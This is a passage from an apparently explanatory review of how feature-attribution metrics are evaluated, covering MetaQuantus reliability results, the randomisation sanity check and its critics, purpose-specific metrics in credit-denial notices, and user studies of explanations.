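| After small changes | 0.80 (1st) | 0.79 (2nd) | 0.65 (3rd) | 1 of 3 ranks kept |
| After disruptive changes | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 2 of 3 scores worse |

This image contributes 0.33 to the third number and 0.67 to the fourth. If all three methods keep their ranks on a second image, the third number across both images is 4/6, or 0.67.

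The calculation ignores the size of the gaps between scores. A and B swapped places by a margin of 0.01, but this counts as much as a swap between the best and worst methods would. The result also depends on the number of methods. A metric that ranked three methods at random would keep a third of the ranks on average, and with six methods it would keep a sixth.

### Results for ten metrics

Hedström and colleagues tested ten metrics, two from each of five Quantus categories. They left out the axiomatic category because its empirical tests are ambiguous. They used four image datasets: ImageNet, MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), and the digits on photographs from the earlier example. For ImageNet, they used 206 images and three attribution methods (Saliency, Gradient x Input and GradientShap). For the other datasets, they used six methods.

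These are the ImageNet results. The last two columns average the tests on inputs and on weights.

| Category | Metric | Combined score | Ranks kept after small changes | Scores worse after disruptive changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Pixel-Flipping | 0.698 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Faithfulness | Faithfulness Correlation | 0.480 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Randomisation | Model Parameter Randomisation | 0.697 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
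| Randomisation | Random Logit | 0.604 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Complexity | Sparseness | 0.636 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Complexity | Complexity | 0.562 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Robustness | Local Lipschitz Estimate | 0.615 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Robustness | Max-Sensitivity | 0.610 | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| Localisation | Relevance Mass Accuracy | 0.580 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| Localisation | Pointing-Game | 0.537 | 0.92 | 0.11 |

No metric came close to 1. The most worrying result is for Faithfulness Correlation, which kept the same ranks after an almost invisible change in only about a third of cases, as random ranking would with three methods. On the other datasets, with six methods, it again did little better than chance, keeping between 0.18 and 0.20 of the ranks when chance is about 0.17. Pixel-Flipping kept about 0.3 on those datasets, which is better than chance but still poor.

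Faithfulness Correlation's ranking may have changed because of randomness in the metric rather than the noise added to the image. The metric picks its subsets of pixels at random, and in this experiment the replacement values were random too, so the ranking would probably change between runs even if the image and the model stayed the same. If so, drawing more subsets should make it steadier. The result also only covers rankings on single images. An average over hundreds of images, which is what most papers report, would vary less.

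Hedström and colleagues also used MetaQuantus to look for better settings for Faithfulness Correlation, trying three baseline values and four subset sizes. The best combination replaced 102 pixels at a time with the average, but all 12 combinations had similar scores. The choice can still matter, because two settings can be equally consistent but rank the attribution methods differently, as they did in the Quantus tutorial.

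The paper concludes that randomisation and robustness metrics are the most reliable overall and that faithfulness metrics rank methods inconsistently. It advises against dropping faithfulness metrics for this reason, because a simple complexity metric can be more consistent but reveal less about the model. The combined score printed for Pixel-Flipping on Fashion-MNIST needs correcting. It is given as 0.530, the same as for Faithfulness Correlation, but Pixel-Flipping's two component scores average 0.611.

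### Why localisation metrics react so little

The localisation metrics did badly on disruptive changes to the input. Pointing-Game scores 1 if the pixel with the highest attribution lies inside the marked region and 0 otherwise. On ImageNet, its score fell in only about 20% of cases. Heavy noise in an image usually scatters the attribution, so more scores should have fallen.

Hedström and colleagues blame the size of the marked regions. In MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the boxes cover about 35% of the image on average and up to 64%. With the largest boxes, a randomly chosen pixel lies inside 64% of the time, so a useless attribution often gets a perfect score. For the digits on photographs, where the box covers only 25% of the image, the share of scores that got worse was 0.53, compared with 0.11 for MNIST.

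The box size is a convincing explanation, although the two datasets also differ in their backgrounds and models. Pointing-Game is also limited because a method that already scores 0 can't score any lower. Its two-value scale makes it look stable, because the scores rarely change. Pointing-Game reacted just as poorly on two transformer models, ViT and SWIN, so the weakness wasn't specific to one kind of network.

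Anyone who uses these metrics should report how much of the image the marked region covers, because a score of 0.6 means little if the region fills 60% of it.

### Can any metric score 1?

One problem with the combined score is the p-value. If a small change moves scores up and down at random, with no overall direction, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it averages about 0.5 even when the metric works as it should. This closely matches the ImageNet results, where the average p-value after small changes was between 0.43 and 0.56 for eight of the ten metrics.

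A metric whose scores fluctuate harmlessly will thus average about 0.5 on the first number. Even if its other three numbers were perfect, its combined score would be 0.875. Pixel-Flipping's 0.698 looks rather better compared with 0.875 than with 1.

The p-value also doesn't measure how far the scores move. If a change raises the score of each of ten images by a tiny but different amount, the p-value is 0.002, the same as if every score had doubled. This probably explains the results for the Complexity metric on MNIST, where small changes to the input left all its rankings intact but the average p-value was 0.009. Slight noise probably shifts the entropy of most attributions in the same direction. Testing more images makes the problem worse, because the Wilcoxon test can then detect even smaller shifts.

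A p-value of 1 is guaranteed only if the scores don't change at all. Hedström and colleagues tested an artificial metric that always returns the same scores, whatever the model, image or attribution. As they intended, it got 1 on both tests with small changes and 0 on both tests with disruptive ones. But its combined score is then 0.5, higher than Faithfulness Correlation's 0.480 on ImageNet. Pointing-Game got the same four scores as the artificial metric when they changed the weights of the MNIST model.

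The tests with disruptive changes have a deeper flaw, because they assume that attributions get worse when the model does, yet a method can explain a scrambled model as faithfully as the original. In the three-feature model from the earlier sections, s = 2a + 1b − 0.5c, suppose that a positive score means "approve" and a negative one "reject". Reversing the sign of every weight changes the score for the input (0.5, 4, 1) from 4.5 to −4.5 and switches the decision. Gradient x Input now returns (−1, −4, 0.5), which is again exactly right, so its Faithfulness Correlation is 1 before and after. The metric is correct not to change, but MetaQuantus would count this as a failure to react.

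Hedström and colleagues partly concede this, saying that their assumption may not always hold and that they don't expect the share of worsened scores to come close to 1 in practice. The four numbers are more useful separately than as an average. The share of ranks kept after small changes is the easiest to interpret, provided the reader compares it with the share expected by chance.

They also warn that reliability does not imply validity, and that people could misuse the tests or misread the results. A metric that always ranked attribution methods alphabetically would keep every rank and so pass the ranking test. Passing is therefore only a minimum requirement, though failing is a good reason to distrust a metric's rankings. The experiments cover only image classification, so they provide no evidence about metrics for tabular data, such as OpenXAI's PGI and PGU.

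### The randomisation test of 2018

The model parameter randomisation test shows why the warning matters. It was one of the best performers in these tests, scoring 0.697 on ImageNet, almost level with Pixel-Flipping, but several groups of researchers had already questioned what it measures.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed the test because heatmaps can look convincing without explaining anything. An edge detector traces the outline of a bird in a photograph, and the result looks like a sensible explanation, but an edge detector uses neither the model nor its training data. If an attribution depends on what the model has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the attribution. The test works as follows:

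1. Compute the attribution for the trained model.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the attribution again.
3. Do the same for the next layer down, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the new attribution is to the original.

score = similarity( φ for the trained model, φ for the randomised model )

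A lower score is better. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the 2018 paper measured similarity in three ways, including rank correlation and structural similarity. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM both did badly. Guided Backpropagation is a version of Gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM combines it with Grad-CAM. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that methods that fail the test are unsuitable for tasks such as debugging a model. They also proposed a second test, which retrains the model on shuffled labels.

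The three-feature model shows both the strength of the idea and its main difficulty. Suppose that scrambling changes the weights from (2, 1, −0.5) to (−0.5, 2, 1):

| Attribution | Trained model | Scrambled model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input itself | (0.5, 4, 1) | (0.5, 4, 1) | 1 |
| Gradient x Input | (1, 4, −0.5) | (−0.25, 8, 1) | 0.5 |
| Gradient | (2, 1, −0.5) | (−0.5, 2, 1) | −0.5 |

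An attribution that copies the input, much like an edge detector, gets the worst possible score. But Gradient also scores much better than Gradient x Input, although both are calculated correctly for both models. Gradient x Input changes less because b has a large value and contributes the most in both models. In this example, the test is valid for rejecting an attribution that does not depend on the model, but not for ranking the other two.

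### Objections to the test

The 2018 experiments compared attributions without their plus and minus signs. Sundararajan and Taly objected in the same year that Integrated Gradients passes the test if the signs are kept. Others questioned the choice of task and the method of randomisation. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) notes that the behaviour it observed depends on how the weights are randomised.

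Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that some of the 2018 findings may reflect the tasks more than the attribution methods. For example, if every image contains one white digit on a black background, a heatmap may highlight the digit whether the model is trained or random, because there is nothing else to highlight. The two maps will then look similar even if the method is sensitive to the model. According to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), which extends the test to networks that locate objects, Yona and Greenfeld combined images so that each contained several objects or parts of objects, and Guided Backpropagation then passed.

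Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a contradiction between two tests. Guided Backpropagation does worse than Gradient, Gradient x Input and Integrated Gradients on the randomisation test, but it did substantially better than all three when they covered image regions with blurred patches in order of importance. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the model's output score back through the network layer by layer, also did substantially better than those three on the second test. They found two explanations for the contradiction.

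The first is that noise improves the score. Structural similarity includes this factor:

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_AB is the covariance of two heatmaps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two heatmaps of unrelated random noise have a covariance of about zero, which makes the factor almost zero and the score close to the best possible. Rank correlation has the same weakness. In the three-feature example, random attributions would average 0, which is better than Gradient x Input's 0.5. Gradients in deep networks tend to be noisy, so the test favours methods based on them. It can't distinguish sensitivity to the model from noise.

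The second explanation is that randomising from the output downwards leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no change to the upper layers can make the grass affect the output, so a faithful attribution has to leave it blank both before and after randomisation. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer near the output of one such network, ResNet-34. The model's scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original ones, and the LRP heatmap barely changed.

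They also proved that strong signals in the lower layers tend to remain influential when the weights are random. If a neuron receives equal numbers of strong and weak signals, and the strong ones are at least ten times larger, the weak ones have at most about a 3% chance of contributing more, according to their formula. A faithful heatmap should therefore still highlight many of the same regions.

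Several of these researchers helped invent LRP, one of the methods that scored poorly on the test, but their argument about noise is mathematical and doesn't depend on which method it helps. The comparison with blurred patches is weaker evidence because, as they admit, altered images are unusual inputs for the model. They accept the principle behind the 2018 test, but recommend using it only to check whether an attribution responds to the model's weights, not to rank methods by how much they respond.

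### The Smooth and Efficient versions

The MetaQuantus group tried to fix the randomisation test with two new versions, which it presented in a workshop paper, *Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023), and added to Quantus. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber et al., 2024) gives the full account.

The Smooth version reduces noise before comparing attributions. It adds slight noise to many copies of the input, averages the attributions over the copies for each model, and compares the averages:

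smooth score = similarity( average φ for the trained model, average φ for the randomised model )

It also randomises the network from the input upwards, so that the lower layers don't keep their trained weights. The results settled at about 50 copies. Gradient-based methods scored worse once the noise was reduced, while Guided Backpropagation hardly changed, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument. The largest gap between methods shrank only a little, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one ImageNet model and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. A user might also object that noise is part of what a method produces, so a test shouldn't reduce it first.

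The Efficient version drops the comparison of heatmaps. It randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more disordered the attribution becomes:

efficient score = ( ξ after − ξ before ) / ξ before

Here ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the attribution's values. If the entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the score is 0.25. A higher score is better. Computing the score takes only two attributions per image, so it is much faster.

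However, a histogram doesn't record which feature has which value, so the Efficient score can miss attributions that move between features. In the three-feature example, scrambling changed Gradient's list from (2, 1, −0.5) to (−0.5, 2, 1). Every feature's attribution changed, but the list contains the same three numbers, so its entropy is unchanged and the Efficient score is 0. Real networks seldom produce such an exact reshuffle, but a heatmap that moved from the bird to the sky could still get a low score.

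The new version changed the rankings considerably. Guided Backpropagation, which the 2018 paper had rejected, moved ahead of Gradient and SmoothGrad. Random attributions did worse than under the original test, which is an improvement, but in some settings LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad still ranked slightly below them. No method was consistently the best. All ten responded to randomisation to some degree, so a yes-or-no version of the test would pass them all and wouldn't help a user choose between them.

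Hedström and colleagues used MetaQuantus to compare the three versions in 16 combinations of dataset, model and attribution methods. The Efficient version had the highest combined score in nine, the Smooth version in seven and the original in none. The differences were small. The averages across all 16 were 0.65 for Efficient, 0.62 for Smooth and 0.61 for the original, and in one case the three scores were 0.651, 0.649 and 0.650. Since a metric that always returns the same number scores 0.5, this is modest evidence of an improvement. It also comes from the group that designed both the new versions and MetaQuantus.

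The original randomisation test is still used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised its network's weights from the output downwards, found little similarity between the heatmaps before and after, and took this as a sign that the heatmaps highlight the regions the model uses. The low similarity is evidence that the heatmaps depend on the weights, but a noisy method that highlighted the wrong regions could also have produced it.

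## The view that the right metric depends on the purpose

Reliability tests can identify a metric that gives erratic results, but they can't show which of two consistent metrics is correct when they disagree. Some researchers think that in many such cases there is no single correct metric for more testing to find, because the metrics test different claims about the model. On this view, the user has to decide which claim the explanation is meant to convey, and then choose a metric that tests that claim.

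An attribution is only a list of numbers. In the three-feature example, Gradient x Input gives b a value of 4, which could mean that removing b would lower the score by 4, that b matters more than a, or that b is enough to produce most of the score. Shanklin and colleagues argue that nobody can judge whether the list is accurate until someone specifies what its numbers are meant to represent. Similarly, a flat map that shows countries' areas correctly distorts their shapes, and which map is better depends on what the reader wants to know.

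### Three choices in every metric

Shanklin and colleagues show that eight faithfulness metrics fit one formula:

faithfulness = combine, over all x′, the assessments of s(x) against s(x′)

Here x is the original input, x′ is an altered one, and s is the model's score for the output that needs explaining. Anyone who designs such a metric has to make three choices:

1. Which altered inputs to compare with the original.
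2. What counts as a favourable response from the model, such as a large drop in the score.
3. How to combine the results, usually by averaging them.

Infidelity, for example, applies random perturbations and averages the squared differences between the model's response and the change the attribution predicts, so smaller differences are better. Faithfulness Correlation uses a correlation instead of an average.

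The eight metrics fall into three groups:

| Group | Metric | Favourable result |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity | The attribution predicts the size of each change |
| Correspondence | Faithfulness Correlation | Larger attributions go with larger drops |
| Dependence | Comprehensiveness | The score falls without the top features |
| Dependence | AOPC | The score falls quickly as top-ranked regions go |
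| Dependence | PGI | The score moves when the top features change |
| Retained support | Sufficiency | The top features alone keep the score high |
| Retained support | Insertion | The score recovers quickly as top features return |
| Retained support | PGU | The score stays put when the other features change |

The formula covers only metrics that leave the model alone, so it excludes ROAR, which retrains the model.

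### A model on which three metrics disagree

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency come from research on text, where an explanation often consists of a few selected words. For an attribution, both metrics use the k features with the highest values:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without the top k), where higher is better

sufficiency = s(x) − s(only the top k), where lower is better

Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two metrics and infidelity can each reverse another's ranking. Their proof uses a model with four features that are either on or off. The input has all four on, and k is 2. These are the scores that matter for the two metrics:

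| Features left on | Score |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 20 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 |

The attribution (2, 4, 3, 1) ranks features 2 and 3 highest, while (2, 1, 4, 3) ranks features 3 and 4 highest. Keeping only features 2 and 3 lowers the score by 13, to 7, while keeping only features 3 and 4 lowers it by 14, to 6, so the first attribution does better on sufficiency. But removing features 2 and 3 lowers the score by 15, to 5, while removing features 3 and 4 lowers it by 19, to 1, so the second attribution does better on comprehensiveness.

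A third attribution, (12, 3, 2, 1), lists exactly how far the score falls when each feature alone goes off. If infidelity's perturbations switch off one feature at a time, this attribution is perfect:

| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
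| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each metric ranks a different attribution first, and the attribution with a perfect infidelity score ranks last on the other two. The calculations involve no sampling, so a more reliable version of any of the metrics would give the same result.

The proof shows that such conflicts can happen, but experiments are needed to find out how often metrics disagree on real models. The conflict between sufficiency and comprehensiveness depends on interactions between features. In the linear three-feature model with a baseline of zero, the two metrics add up to 4.5 for any choice of top features, so the best choice on one is also the best on the other.

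### Different claims or faulty measurements?

Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three possible reasons for disagreement. Researchers may have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, they may share the idea but make it precise in different ways, or they may agree on exactly what to measure and differ only in how well they measure it. Only the third calls for better measurement, and they argue that the second explains most of the differences between the eight metrics.

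One of their arguments is that the common formula reproduces each metric's rankings exactly, so the metrics define different quantities instead of approximating the same one. But different formulas don't prove that researchers had different targets. A doctor can estimate body fat from the thickness of a skinfold or from a patient's weight under water. These are different quantities, but if the two estimates disagree, at least one is wrong.

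Their other argument, that an attribution doesn't come with a statement of what it means, is stronger. If one reader takes a list to mean that the features on it are enough and another takes it to mean that they are necessary, better measurement won't make the two claims the same. Shanklin and colleagues also concede that some choices, such as the baseline value, could be part of either the claim or the measurement.

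### What a credit-denial notice has to claim

Their test case is the notice that US lenders must send to rejected applicants under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. The official commentary, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, says that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. But the lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The commentary doesn't require a specific number of reasons, but it says that more than four are unlikely to help.

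A recent change in the law left these notice requirements in place, as Shanklin and colleagues note. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the new rule, in force since July 21, 2026, ended the "effects test", under which a policy could count as discriminatory because of its results.

The commentary gives two acceptable ways to choose reasons. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. The two methods can give different answers. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for credit history and 30 for existing debt, while people who only just passed average 35 and 40, and all applicants average 38 and 52. The largest gap is in credit history under the first method and in debt under the second. The CFPB also accepts any other method that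 gives substantially similar results to either of these.

In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method for more complex models. They compare the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve, and combine related features into factors that a notice could name, such as credit history. Then they switch the factors one at a time from the reference values to the applicant's, record how much each switch raises the predicted risk of default, and average each factor's effect over every possible order of switching. The notice names the factors with the largest averages.

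Shanklin and colleagues prove that this procedure selects the same reasons as maximising a version of Faithfulness Correlation. The procedure therefore already contains a metric, and its choices need justification. Shanklin and colleagues examine two of those choices.

#### The reference profile

They argue for a reference close to the approval threshold, because the notice should explain why the lender said no instead of yes and show applicants where they fell short. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this, but its published example uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature, which may be far better than the applicant needed for approval.

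The argument from the notice's purpose is good. The legal support is weaker, because the commentary equally allows a comparison with all applicants. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) notes that the factors' shares always add up to the gap between applicant and reference, but this mathematical property doesn't show that the reference was appropriate. A large share for revolving credit also doesn't show whether the notice should mention high utilisation (the proportion of available credit in use), a high balance or a low limit.

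#### Factors that act together

The treatment of interactions is harder to justify. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation raise the log odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5:

| Factor | Share under the Wells Fargo method | Reduction if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
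| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. If the utilisation figure in the applicant's file was wrong, the applicant would not learn of the error from the notice, although correcting it would help more than correcting either listed factor.

Ranking factors by the last column isn't clearly better. Credit history and utilisation would come first, but because they interact, correcting both removes only 4 in total, compared with 5.5 for late payments and inquiries. Correcting late payments and either one of the interacting factors removes the most, 7. That pair would score highest on comprehensiveness, which removes the named factors together. Ranking by single corrections also fails when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, since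 correcting only one leaves the penalty in place and both factors score zero.

Shanklin and colleagues leave this choice open. Splitting a joint effect avoids counting it twice, but pointing to the most consequential factors better helps applicants find errors. In this example, a notice with four reasons would avoid the problem by naming every factor, but real models often have more than four.

The case study settles one choice fairly well, leaves another unresolved, and postpones the questions of what counts as a favourable response and how to combine the results. It includes no experiment with real notices or applicants. It is useful in practice because it exposes choices that a lender might otherwise make by accepting a default setting.

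### Stating the problem before choosing a method

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, want researchers to consider the purpose even earlier, before they design an algorithm. They object that inventors usually design the algorithm first and then look for uses. The inventors of LIME, for example, never defined which features it should highlight. When an algorithm serves as its own definition of importance in this way, nobody can show that it is wrong.

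They propose six steps:

1. Find out what users and other affected people need to know.
2. Turn each need into a formal problem.
3. Design a method that solves it.
4. Analyse mathematically whether the method meets the requirements.
5. Test it on data with known answers.
6. Improve other qualities, such as robustness.

Haufe and colleagues see a role for Quantus only in the last step. Their examples show why the first step matters. A regulator may want to know whether sex or race unduly affects hiring decisions. A doctor may want to know whether a model relies on features with no biological relevance, and a developer may want to know which features the model doesn't use and can do without. They argue that no single explanation can answer all three questions. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) similarly says that an explanation's purpose determines what it has to explain, which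 could be the model's prediction or the real-world outcome behind that prediction.

Stating a question formally can also show that it can't be answered with the available data. Haufe and colleagues cite work that defined the smallest set of real-world actions that would reverse a model's decision. Under that definition, finding these actions generally requires complete knowledge of the causes behind the data, which researchers rarely have.

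Unlike Shanklin and colleagues, they doubt that faithfulness, however precisely defined, is enough for most purposes. A faithfulness metric gives a good score to an attribution that highlights a suppressor variable, such as the noise sensor in the earlier example, because removing that variable makes predictions worse. They therefore require important features to be statistically associated with the outcome when the purpose is model diagnosis, scientific discovery or choosing interventions.

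This requirement doesn't suit every purpose on their own list. A developer who deleted the noise sensor as an unused feature would harm the model. A credit notice would probably also have to name a suppressor that was a principal reason for the denial, since the rules concern the factors the lender actually scored. Both cases support the general call to state the problem first, but they count against a single formal requirement.

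Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can formally prove that a formal definition of the problem captures what people wanted. They recommend that specialists from several fields work out the definition together, so the process still depends on judgement.

### Judging explanations by whether they help people

Other researchers think the final test of an explanation is whether it helps someone do a task. A complete list of a network's weights would be perfectly faithful, but almost nobody could use it. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, therefore measured whether explanations taught people to predict what a model would do:

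utility = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them

They recruited 1,150 people online. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's answers, and most also saw heatmaps from one of six attribution methods. Participants then predicted the model's answers on seven new images without heatmaps.

The most useful method depended on the task. When the model told huskies from wolves by the background, Grad-CAM had the highest utility (1.34), and Gradient without signs was not significantly better than no explanation. On a task with leaves from two plant families, Gradient without signs was among the best methods (1.13). On a task with two similar kinds of fox, no method helped.

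They then compared utility with Deletion, a faithfulness metric that removes pixels in order of importance, much like Pixel-Flipping. Deletion scores predicted utility poorly, and the relationship was, if anything, slightly negative. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) also found, in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, that automatic scores correlated poorly with how well people and an image classifier performed together.

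These results don't prove that faithfulness is irrelevant to users. Colin and colleagues compared only six methods, whose heatmaps also look different, and Grad-CAM's coarse patches may be easier to read. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided this problem by changing only the accuracy of the explanation. They showed 200 people curves that a simulated AI sorted by whether a certain stretch contained a peak or a valley. A heatmap overlapped with the right stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%.

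| Overlap with the correct region | Participants' accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%, while the difference between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. So correct explanations helped people, at least on this artificial task, but small differences in correctness may not matter. Even with perfect heatmaps, only 14 of 51 participants could describe the pattern the AI used.

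Together, the two studies leave two explanations for the weak link between metrics and usefulness. The differences in faithfulness between common methods may be too small to help people, or the metrics may measure faithfulness badly. Baer and colleagues set the correctness themselves and used no metric, so their study can't distinguish between these explanations.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations in a more realistic setting. Its 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews in which they judged whether cases were risky. The researchers kept the display the same while switching between eight versions of Shapley values. The version that replaces missing features with zero had the best Deletion score, but the odds that participants rated it clear were 0.57 times the average. None of the usual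 metrics, including faithfulness and stability, was positively associated with clarity or confidence.

No version made the analysts more accurate, so the study can't establish which metric predicts better decisions. Several versions did make them more confident, which shows that asking people what they think of an explanation can be misleading.

Using many metrics may not solve the problem. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) studied explanations that describe how an input would have to change to get a different decision. Combining metrics didn't reliably improve predictions of how people rated the explanations, and adding metrics often made the predictions worse. That result concerns a different kind of explanation and people's opinions of it, so it is only indirect evidence about feature attributions.

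Colin and colleagues put the cost of a user test at only about $50 per method and task. But user tests measure usefulness, which can't replace faithfulness when an explanation is required to be accurate. For example, a credit notice that gave helpful advice unrelated to the reasons for the denial would still break the rules.

### Noise, settings and metrics that don't work

Critics can accept that purpose matters and still argue that much of the disagreement between metrics has more mundane causes. In the Quantus tutorial described earlier, Occlusion's rank changed with the settings of a single metric, and part of that change was probably sampling noise, which a difference in purpose can't explain.

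Other settings are harder to classify. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study with breast MRI scans, notes that removal tests depend on how much of the image each step alters, what replaces it, and whether the test follows the predicted class or the correct one. The choice of class changes the question being tested. If the model has missed a tumour, following the predicted class tests an explanation of the mistake, while following the correct class tests what evidence of the tumour the model picked up. A change from small patches to slightly larger ones is more likely a technical detail.

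Repeating a test with more samples helps to separate disagreement caused by noise, which shrinks, from disagreement caused by the settings or the formula, which remains. Researchers may also defend any awkward result by saying that their metric tests a different claim. They can guard against this by stating the claim and the settings before they see the scores.

A metric chosen for a good reason may still not work. In the MetaQuantus experiments, Faithfulness Correlation did little better than chance at ranking image explanations consistently. A lender with a ten-factor credit model could avoid sampling noise by testing all 1,022 groups of factors (excluding the empty group and the full set), but a photograph with thousands of pixels has too many groups to test.

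Even two metrics for the same claim can differ in quality. The standard versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness keep or remove whole words and treat all the selected words alike. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, masked random parts of each word's numerical representation in proportion to the word's attribution. Across several language tasks, these softer versions were consistently better at scoring the more faithful explanations higher. Someone who needs to know whether a few words are enough to support a prediction has good reason to choose sufficiency, but needs a test of the metrics to choose between its versions.

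## Do metrics of the same property rank methods alike?

Two faithfulness metrics should rank attribution methods in roughly the same order even if their scales differ, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers in the same room should agree on which day was warmest. If they don't, at least one of the metrics is noisy or measures something else, or "faithfulness" covers several different things, as Shanklin and colleagues argue.

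Agreement between metrics proves less than disagreement, because metrics can share a source of error. In the three-feature example, three metrics favoured Gradient x Input because they all used a baseline of zero.

Noise also limits how closely two metrics can agree. Psychologists have the same problem with personality tests and use this formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂)

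Here r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two tests, where a test's reliability is its correlation with a repeat of itself. If two metrics measure exactly the same property but each has a reliability of 0.5, the correlation between them will be about 0.5. So a low correlation doesn't by itself show that two metrics measure different things.

### Treating metrics like psychological tests

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) applied ideas from psychological testing to faithfulness metrics. It treated the network as the person taking the tests, each attribution method as a test, each image as a rater who gives the tests, and the metric's values as the scores.

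They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and used all 10,000 test images. The four attribution methods were the absolute value of the gradient, Gradient x Input, a version of SHAP for deep networks, and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes relevance back through the layers. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network, served as a control.

One of their metrics was AOPC, which removes pixels one after another and averages the drop in the model's output:

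AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [ f(x) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ] for k = 1 to L

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k removals, and L was at most 100 of the 1,024 pixels. A higher score is better if the most relevant pixels are removed first, and a lower score is better if the least relevant are removed first. Their other metric, Faithfulness, removes one pixel at a time and correlates the drops with the attributions. They replaced removed pixels with the average colour or random colours.

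#### Does a metric rank the methods the same way on every image?

Tomsett and colleagues call this inter-rater reliability and measure it with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means that every image produces the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings look random. These are the results, with L = 100 for AOPC:

| Metric | Average colour | Random colours | Average colour, no edge detector | Random colours, no edge detector |
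|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| AOPC, most relevant first | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least relevant first | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. Even at the highest value, 0.48, the images disagreed about half as much as random rankings would.

This is a good reason not to assume that the best method on average is also the best for a particular image. It is weaker evidence that the metrics are faulty, because SHAP may really explain some images better than Gradient does and others worse.

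#### Do the scores of different methods rise and fall together?

Inter-method reliability is the rank correlation across images between two methods' scores on the same metric, averaged over all pairs of methods. Without the edge detector, it was between 0.47 and 0.67 for AOPC with the most relevant pixels first, and between 0.13 and 0.18 for Faithfulness.

A high AOPC doesn't necessarily mean the attribution is good. If the network has low confidence in its prediction for an image, removing almost any pixels may lower its output, which raises every method's AOPC. The metric would then measure how fragile the prediction is more than how good the attribution is.

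#### Do different metrics give the same method similar scores?

This is internal consistency, which they measured with the rank correlation between two metrics across images, separately for each method:

| Pair of metrics | Gradient without signs | Gradient x Input | SHAP | Deep Taylor | Edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness and AOPC, most relevant first | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
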